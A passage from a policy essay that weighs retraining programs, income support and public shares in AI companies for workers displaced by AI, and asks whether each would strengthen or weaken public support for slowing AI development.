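Retraining may also speed up AI adoption. Most US firms still don't use AI, plausibly in part because they lack staff who know how to use it. If training removes that obstacle, employers will buy more AI, and their payments will help fund more powerful models. The size of this effect is unknown. Trained staff may be better at catching an AI system's mistakes, which could prevent accidents at work, but they can't do anything about a dangerous model inside a developer's data center.

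### Training for work that AI does not do

Job Corps, a federal program founded in the 1960s, gives people aged 16 to 24 free room and board while they finish high school and learn a trade. Ed Brady, whose nonprofit trains home builders on many of the program's campuses, calls building "as AI-proof as you can get." The Trump administration tried to close 99 of the campuses in 2025, but courts blocked the closures. Enrollment fell from about 24,000 to 11,600 before recovering to around 20,000 by July 2026, according to WKNO's *After a year of uncertainty, Job Corps is making a comeback* (2026).

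Training a plumber to work in people's homes has essentially no direct effect on catastrophic risk, because it doesn't make AI cheaper, more capable or more widely used. But a plumber can use the same skills to help build data centers, and a public training program doesn't necessarily control where its graduates work. KUNC's *Job Corps is having a comeback and teaching potentially ‘AI-proof’ trades* (2026) notes that data centers are already increasing demand for construction workers, at least temporarily.

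Job Corps also couldn't take in most displaced workers. A 45-year-old bookkeeper is too old to enroll, and the residential model is expensive. The administration estimated that ending the program would save about $1.6 billion a year, or roughly $67,000 for each of its 24,000 places. At that price, a year of training for a million displaced workers would cost $67 billion. Most adults don't need room and board, so a program for them could cost much less.

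### How well retraining has worked

The best American evidence comes from a randomized evaluation of services under the Workforce Investment Act, the main federal job-training law until 2014. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers assigned more than 30,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen areas to one of three groups by lottery, and reports the results. The first group could use only basic services such as job listings. The second could also get one-on-one help from a counselor, and the third could get all of this and apply for training money.

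Over the next 30 months, access to a counselor raised earnings by an estimated 7 to 20 percent, depending on the data source. Adding access to training money did not raise earnings or employment further.

This result is discouraging, but it doesn't show that training is useless. Many people who couldn't get the program's training money found courses elsewhere, so the comparison understates the effect of the training itself. If access to the money led only one extra person in ten to train, and training raised each person's earnings by $3,000, the groups' average earnings would differ by just $300. People also earn less while they study, and 30 months leaves little time to make that up. The study included low-income adults as well as people who had lost their jobs.

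Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lose their jobs to imports, is a closer parallel to AI displacement. It pays for training and provides income while people study. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar unemployed people who hadn't used the program. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. But the study wasn't randomized. Workers whose industry has collapsed may have worse prospects than others who look similar in the data, and matching can't fully correct for that.

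Hyman (2018) partly avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Labor Department officials decide whether imports caused a layoff, and some are more lenient than others. Cases are assigned to officials almost at random, so Hyman could compare workers who got help mainly because their official was lenient with similar workers whom a strict official turned down. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total. Their yearly advantage shrank over time.

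Hyman's method is more convincing than matching, and his longer follow-up helps explain why the earlier study found losses. But his result applies to borderline cases, and the program combines training with income support and job-search help, so training may not explain the whole effect. Together, the studies suggest that help from a counselor benefits workers fairly quickly, while longer retraining can benefit them if the new occupation lasts.

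### Why AI displacement could be harder or easier

The jobs that workers retrain for may not last either, because of AI. Launchpad Philly, a nonprofit that teaches coding to young people in Philadelphia, opened in 2022, when programmers were in high demand. AI changed the job market while its first students were still in training, according to Chalkbeat's *AI forces coding program to revamp how it prepares Philly students* (2026). The 12 students who finished the intensive course in 2025 had trouble finding full-time work. The program is rewriting its curriculum, but its director, Dannyelle Austin, said the staff no longer knew which jobs and skills to aim for.

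A worker who takes a course now risks losing her new occupation to AI too. Suppose a course costs her $10,000 in lost pay and then raises her earnings by $6,000 a year. After ten years she is $50,000 ahead. If AI takes over the new occupation after three years, she is only $8,000 ahead, and if it does so after one year, she has lost $4,000. Short courses reduce this risk but teach less.

AI could also affect many occupations at once. When imports closed a furniture factory, its workers could try to move into offices or warehouses that imports didn't threaten. If AI shrinks several kinds of office work at the same time, displaced workers will compete for the same remaining jobs. In 26 policy games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, former officials, business leaders and AI experts acted out an economic crisis caused by artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that could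 do most work people do). In nearly every game, players warned that such a system could displace workers far faster than retraining programs could respond. These warnings are informed opinions about an imagined crisis, so they are weaker evidence than the training studies.

A shortage in a trade also doesn't guarantee work everywhere. *Who's Hiring the Technicians Trained to Build Broadband Networks?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that some technicians in California whom AT&T or Frontier Communications laid off after eight to ten years are still waiting for jobs. Meta's academy trains beginners for the same field in four weeks.

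There are also reasons for optimism about retraining. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts that AI's effects on jobs will be uneven, which would let governments concentrate help on the workers who need it. Many displaced office workers will live in cities with a range of employers, unlike workers in a town with a single factory. Some trades also pay well. On California's publicly funded broadband projects, the base rate for a fully qualified telecommunications technician is $51 to $54 an hour. But reaching that rate takes years, and some 50-year-old accountants will be unable or unwilling to do the work.

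The speed of change may matter most. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that quick changes would make it hard for workers to adjust, while more gradual adoption could make the adjustment more orderly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. A slower rollout would give colleges time to learn which occupations are growing and graduates more years to use their training, so retraining would probably work better alongside a slowdown than in place of one.

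Governments can't wait to find out which forecast is right, because programs take time to set up. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026 by the Washington research group Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Counseling is a good place to start because it helped people in the randomized study and doesn't require predicting what AI will be able to do in ten years.

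### Whether retraining weakens the demand for a slowdown

Some supporters of retraining present it as an alternative to slowing AI. The think tank Third Way argues that policymakers can't stop technological change but can prepare Americans to thrive through it. Mint's opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* warns that without retraining and support for displaced workers, "we never reach the promised AI era at all." On that view, retraining protects AI progress from a public backlash. People who want a slowdown could see retraining as another version of Hodel's hats, a personal remedy that makes it easier to avoid addressing the cause.

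No published study seems to have tested whether retraining changes support for slowing AI, but trade policy provides some indirect evidence. In 1962, President Kennedy offered Trade Adjustment Assistance partly to win union support for lower tariffs, and the AFL-CIO backed the law. The government then approved no workers' applications until 1969, and in the early 1970s the federation began supporting limits on imports. Unions may have supported lower tariffs only while they believed the promise of help, although growing imports would have worried them anyway.

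*Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) found that between the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, the incumbent party lost support where foreign competition had eliminated jobs, but lost less where the government had approved more of the affected workers for assistance. This suggests that assistance reduces anger at the government. It doesn't show that voters became any happier about imports, and the assistance included income as well as training. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) cites research that links failure to deal with economic disruption to the rise of right-wing populism.

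Retraining can also make a restriction easier to accept. In 2018, Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the country's coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and investment in mining areas. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2024) found that the party's vote share rose in coal-mining towns in 2019 compared with similar places elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a larger industry, because few miners remained by then and early retirement may have mattered more to them than training.

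Judging by the Spanish and American cases, help seems to reduce opposition among the people a change harms, whether the change is more imports or fewer coal mines. If the same holds for AI, which is still conjecture, retraining claims clerks would tend to make AI more acceptable, while retraining electricians who lose work on half-built data centers would tend to make a freeze more acceptable. Most current proposals would help people displaced by AI, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez freeze offers construction workers no retraining, so for now retraining is more likely to weaken the demand for a slowdown.

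A law can pay for retraining and also slow AI a little. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September 2026. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, the bill would tax AI use, digital advertising and excess profits, and the money could go toward retraining displaced workers. The tax on AI use would make automation somewhat more expensive, and the training would help people already out of work. But colleges and training companies that came to depend on this funding would lose money if AI use fell.

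## Income support and public shares in AI companies

Income support gives money to people for whom retraining is of little use, such as a 62-year-old bookkeeper who never finds another job or a family that can't pay next month's rent. It makes displacement less painful without slowing it, and on its own it neither raises nor lowers catastrophic risk. But if the government funds it from the profits of AI companies, everyone who receives a payment has some reason to want those profits to grow.

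### Support paid from general taxes

Unemployment benefit replaces part of a lost wage, for up to 26 weeks in most states. A longer benefit would give a laid-off claims clerk more time to find suitable work, though some people would also search less urgently. Wage insurance starts only when she takes a new, lower-paid job, so it doesn't help people who can't find work. If she used to earn $60,000 and now earns $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays her $10,000 a year. A basic income goes to everyone, employed or not.

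Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) recommends two less obvious forms of support: health insurance that people keep when they lose a job, and monthly instead of yearly payments of the earned income tax credit, a refund for low-paid workers. The credit depends on earnings, so it would do more for someone whose hours are cut because of AI than for someone with no job.

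OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically once AI disruption passes a set threshold, so people out of work wouldn't have to wait for Congress to act. But a trigger needs timely figures, and those from Hawley and Warner's jobs bill would come months late.

None of these payments rises when AI companies earn more. A clerk's unemployment benefit would be the same in a year when frontier training stopped. AI companies' earnings do affect the treasury, which taxes the companies and their shareholders, but those taxes are only part of its income.

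Most federal revenue comes from people's earnings, so AI job losses could reduce it just as more people needed help, unless growth elsewhere made up the difference. A basic income of $1,000 a month for 270 million adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year. Politicians and AI companies have therefore started to look at funding income support from AI profits instead of general taxes.

### From a 5 percent stake to half the company

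In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings. Under the plan, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could hold "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels favors the idea because the richest 10 percent of Americans own 93 percent of equities.

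OpenAI left open where the fund's first money would come from, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the whole set of ideas as "early and exploratory." According to Gardels, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a more specific proposal elsewhere, under which companies above a certain value would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. A fund that kept every share would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years.

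Altman has also offered the government a one-time stake in OpenAI. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes talks about a 5 percent stake, worth nearly $43 billion at the company's valuation at the time. Altman wants Google, Meta, Anthropic and other American developers to contribute the same share to a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, OpenAI's contribution would give each of 340 million Americans about $6 a year.

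The Trump administration has discussed several versions of a public stake in AI companies. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, reports that the talks centered on companies giving up shares voluntarily. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments.

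Senator Sanders would go much further. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the stock of every AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, as a one-time tax paid in shares. He estimates the fund's value at nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). It would pay out 5 percent of that a year, or $350 billion, about $1,030 per American. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's shareholder votes to block decisions that hurt the public. They would have to sell their own AI holdings, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*.

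Paying households could gradually reduce the fund's voting power. OpenAI and Anthropic still lose money, according to TAG24. Companies that lose money rarely pay dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell some of its shares in them, along with the votes attached, to make the payments. If it sold 5 percent of its remaining shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years.

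### What governments had done by December 2026

The federal government appears to have neither created an AI wealth fund nor taken a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by early December. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders introduced his wealth fund bill on June 18. TAG24 gave it virtually no chance of passing, and it will lapse in January along with the other unpassed bills. Trump said "I might" when asked in the autumn whether the government would take stakes in the two companies, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed the idea with his administration.

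The US government owns part of the chip maker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for a 9.9 percent stake in August 2025 and received no board seat. The deal is the largest of 14 announced chip deals and one of 43 equity deals in total since Trump returned to office, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Nobody has tied these deals to payments for displaced workers.

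In October, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada's government would invest up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere, an AI developer based in Toronto. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on jobs and investment in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table." But a minister had already promised to make Cohere a "Canadian champion," which is awkward for a government that might one day need to restrain the company. Britain, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and several other countries have also begun to include AI-focused sovereign funds in their long-term plans, according to Fortune (2026).

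### Amodei's two sets of measures

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes safety and economic measures together. He bases the safety measures on aviation. An outside tester would have to examine every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse a release over the four risks described earlier. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report serious incidents promptly.

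To help workers, he would start by collecting better statistics on displacement. He would then add incentives to keep people employed, such as wage insurance, even if they made the economy less efficient. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he expects that many people will need long-term income support. This could be a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, or accounts that give everyone some capital.

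Each set of measures can work without the other. Congress could require testing without spending anything on displaced workers, and Anthropic published its testing proposal and its jobs framework as separate documents. OpenAI's list also separates them, with a wealth fund in one half and audits and plans for containing dangerous models in the other.

However, the two kinds of remedy are connected through funding. Amodei expects AI's productivity gains to offset the cost of protecting jobs, and he expects fast growth to provide the tax base for income support. A government that often blocked models could slow that growth, and he doesn't discuss how that would affect the payments.

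This problem may be less serious than it seems. Blocking one dangerous model wouldn't stop sales of other models. Slower AI progress should also displace fewer people, so the government would need less money for income support, though people who had already lost their jobs would still need it. And a catastrophe would do far more damage to the tax base than a blocked release.

Amodei also sees a political connection. He thinks people who oppose data centers are largely expressing broader economic worries, and that they will keep doing so indirectly until policy addresses those worries. If he is right, good income support would make a data center freeze less popular. His company needs data centers and would benefit from that, but this doesn't make him wrong.

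### What a pause would cost the public

Suppose AI companies have $200 billion in annual revenue and the government takes 3 percent, perhaps through a token tax. That would raise $6 billion a year, or about $22 for each of 270 million adults, which would cover the basic income in the earlier example for about 16 hours. Hardly anyone would oppose a pause to protect such a small payment.

But if AI revenue doubles every year, the payment reaches $178 after three years. If a halt keeps revenue flat for one of those years, the payment is $89, and as long as the doubling continues, every later payment is also half what it would have been. A pause in training alone would reduce payments less, because companies could keep selling their existing models. The public has little financial interest in growth when the payments begin, and that interest becomes large only if the payments grow enough to replace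 wages.

Who gets the money also matters. The Straits Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026) put job losses from AI at more than 115,000 in the first months of 2026. Such counts are unreliable, for the reasons that make the jobs bill difficult, but $6 billion divided among that many people is about $52,000 each. A payment to everyone would give the whole country a small incentive to want AI revenue to grow. Paying only displaced workers would create a very large incentive for a much smaller group, who would otherwise be among the most likely supporters of a slowdown.

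A pause would affect a fund that owns shares sooner than a government that taxes revenue. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so they can fall on the day a pause is announced, long before sales change. In September 2026, shares in Micron, Dell and GE Vernova, whose profits depend partly on the AI boom, fell in a wider sell-off after Amodei warned about the risks of moving ahead with more powerful systems, according to NDTV's *Trump's Family Invests Heavily In AI As He Resists Slowdown Calls*. If a pause cut the value of Sanders's fund by 20 percent, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,030 to $824.

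Sanders told AP that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. He is right that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares. But a family of four that relied on $4,000 a year would still lose income if the payments fell by a quarter or half. Futurism makes a similar objection to OpenAI's fund, saying that it would tie people's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts and that the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. The Intel stake shows how large the swings can be. Mint reported that its value reached $61 billion in 2026, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks.

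Some supporters of public stakes in AI companies want the public to have an interest in the companies' success. Trump said in June that if Americans can benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better." A more sympathetic public and government could be worth far more to the companies than 5 percent of their stock. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things.

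Officials would also have a conflict of interest, because the government would regulate companies whose profits it shared. This could distort competition. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it would gain financially from blocking an Anthropic model and approving a similar one from OpenAI. Amodei wants protection against political favoritism in any power to block models, and owning a stake in only one company would make that protection harder to provide.

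Trump's own finances raise the same problem on a smaller scale. He holds shares in chip makers and has bought shares in data center suppliers while calling warnings about AI's dangers "a hoax." The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Trump says he opposes a slowdown because of competition with China. Outsiders can't tell whether the shares influence his position, which is a good reason to avoid such conflicts.

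### What states did for tobacco money

American states have already come to rely on money from an industry they were trying to restrain. In November 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the largest cigarette companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay roughly $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The yearly payment falls when national cigarette sales fall, so the states lose money when people quit. Several states also borrowed against future payments.

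The states' dependence on tobacco payments was clearest in 2003. An Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes and required a $12 billion bond before the company could appeal. Philip Morris warned that the bond might bankrupt it and that it might miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than 30 states, which had sued the company in the 1990s, then asked the court to reduce the bond.

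The evidence on everyday tobacco policy is weaker. In a 2002 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Gross and colleagues found that the average state put only about 6 percent of its 2001 settlement money into tobacco control. This is weak evidence of dependence, because legislators had many other uses for the money. In a 2014 article in PLOS ONE, Jayawardhana and colleagues compared settlement payments with an index of the strength of each state's tobacco control in four years between 1999 and 2006. Higher payments per person were associated with weaker control. The money may have made states more lenient, but the correlation could have other causes.

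Many states also raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in restaurants and bars during the 2000s, so the payments didn't prevent strict policies. The settlement's formula may explain why. Suppose the companies pay the states $8 billion a year and one state receives 2 percent, or $160 million. If that state's antismoking program reduces national sales by 1 percent, total payments fall by about $80 million, but the state loses only $1.6 million. It could easily save more than that on health care. But a bankruptcy would put the whole $160 million at risk.

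A federal AI fund would not have this protection. A national pause would affect every American developer, and the fund would bear its full share of the loss instead of 2 percent of it. The tobacco case therefore probably understates how strongly a federal fund could influence decisions about a pause, although a government can clearly still regulate an industry whose money is in its budget.

### Why votes and diversification pull apart

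Sanders has a good reply to the charge that his fund would make the public want faster AI. Shares carry votes, and he wants the public to use them. Americans "must have the ability to slow it down," he said in Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. Half the votes would be enough to defeat most proposals that need a shareholder majority. The Straits Times says the plan also includes board seats, which would let public representatives see internal information that outside evaluators have struggled to get.

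The use of that power would depend on who the commissioners were. Trump, who opposes slowing AI, would nominate the first ones if the bill passed during his term. The Senate could reject his nominees, but that could leave seats empty and wouldn't produce commissioners who wanted a slowdown. Even an ideal commission would have conflicting duties, because it would manage the shares that pay for household dividends and also decide when to block actions that might make those shares more valuable.

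Another reply is to diversify, since a fund with shares in many industries would lose less in an AI slowdown. TAG24 reports that Norway's sovereign fund, which Sanders cites as a model, holds no more than 10 percent of any public company. OpenAI's proposal would also spread the money beyond AI developers.

However, ordinary stock market funds are less diversified than they seem. Invesco's *AI in Sovereign Investing*, based on interviews with professionals at 90 sovereign funds and 54 central banks, notes that broad index funds are now a significant bet on a few large technology companies. If 30 percent of an index fund's value were in shares that depend on AI, and a pause cut the price of those shares by 20 percent, the fund would lose 6 percent. That is much less than a fund holding only those shares would lose, but for a fund as large as Sanders's it is still $420 billion.

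Diversifying also means selling AI company shares and losing the votes they carry. With ordinary shares, the commission can't both have a large say in what AI companies do and make household payments mostly independent of AI.

The third reply is that someone with a secure income can support a slowdown without risking their livelihood, while someone who needs the next technology boom to find work may not be able to. The Spanish coal agreement described earlier gives this some support, because voters in mining towns accepted closures that came with compensation. But the income has to be secure during the slowdown itself. Unemployment benefit funded by general taxes meets that condition, but a dividend that falls when AI shares fall pays people least when the government most needs their patience.

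### Designs that reduce the conflict

The simplest solution is to promise displaced workers a fixed benefit by law and put AI taxes into the general budget. Workers would receive the same amount whether AI companies did well or badly. The treasury would still lose revenue in a pause, but unlike a household living on a dividend, it could borrow or use other taxes.

If a government wants public ownership, the terms matter a lot. The table assumes a 5 percent yearly payout, 340 million people, and a pause that cuts the value of AI shares by 20 percent. The 5 percent stakes are in the same companies that Sanders's bill covers.

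| Design | Yearly payment per person | Loss in a pause | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund, half of each AI company | $1,030 | $206 | Half the votes |
| The same fund moved into a broad index, 30% AI | $1,030 | $62 | Very little |
| 5% stakes in the same AI companies | $103 | $21 | Small, and none if the shares carry no votes |
| A golden share | None | None | A veto over named decisions |

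A golden share gives its owner a veto over certain company decisions but no share of the profits. SAN reports that the U.S. government obtained one in U.S. Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company, and that it covers decisions such as closing plants. A similar share in an AI developer could cover the start of a very large training run or the release of a model that had failed safety tests. It would give the public control over these decisions without a profit motive to favor growth. But a president could use the veto to reward or punish particular companies, or never use it. A law with clear standards and a right of appeal would probably be safer than a veto held by one office.

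Even if a fund holds ordinary shares, one agency could manage the money while another, with no responsibility for the fund's returns, makes safety decisions about models. Taking the same percentage of every large developer, as Altman suggests, would also remove the temptation to favor one of them.

Payments can be steadier than share prices. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that dividend formulas might need to adapt, though it doesn't tie this to a pause. If Sanders's fund based each payment on its average value over the past five years, a 20 percent fall in its value would reduce each person's payment by about $41 in the first year instead of $206. The reduction would reach the full $206 by the fifth year if prices didn't recover. A reserve could cover the gap for longer. The commission could keep two years of payments ($700 billion, or a tenth of the fund)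 in government bonds, with a rule that household payments stay the same during any pause the government orders.
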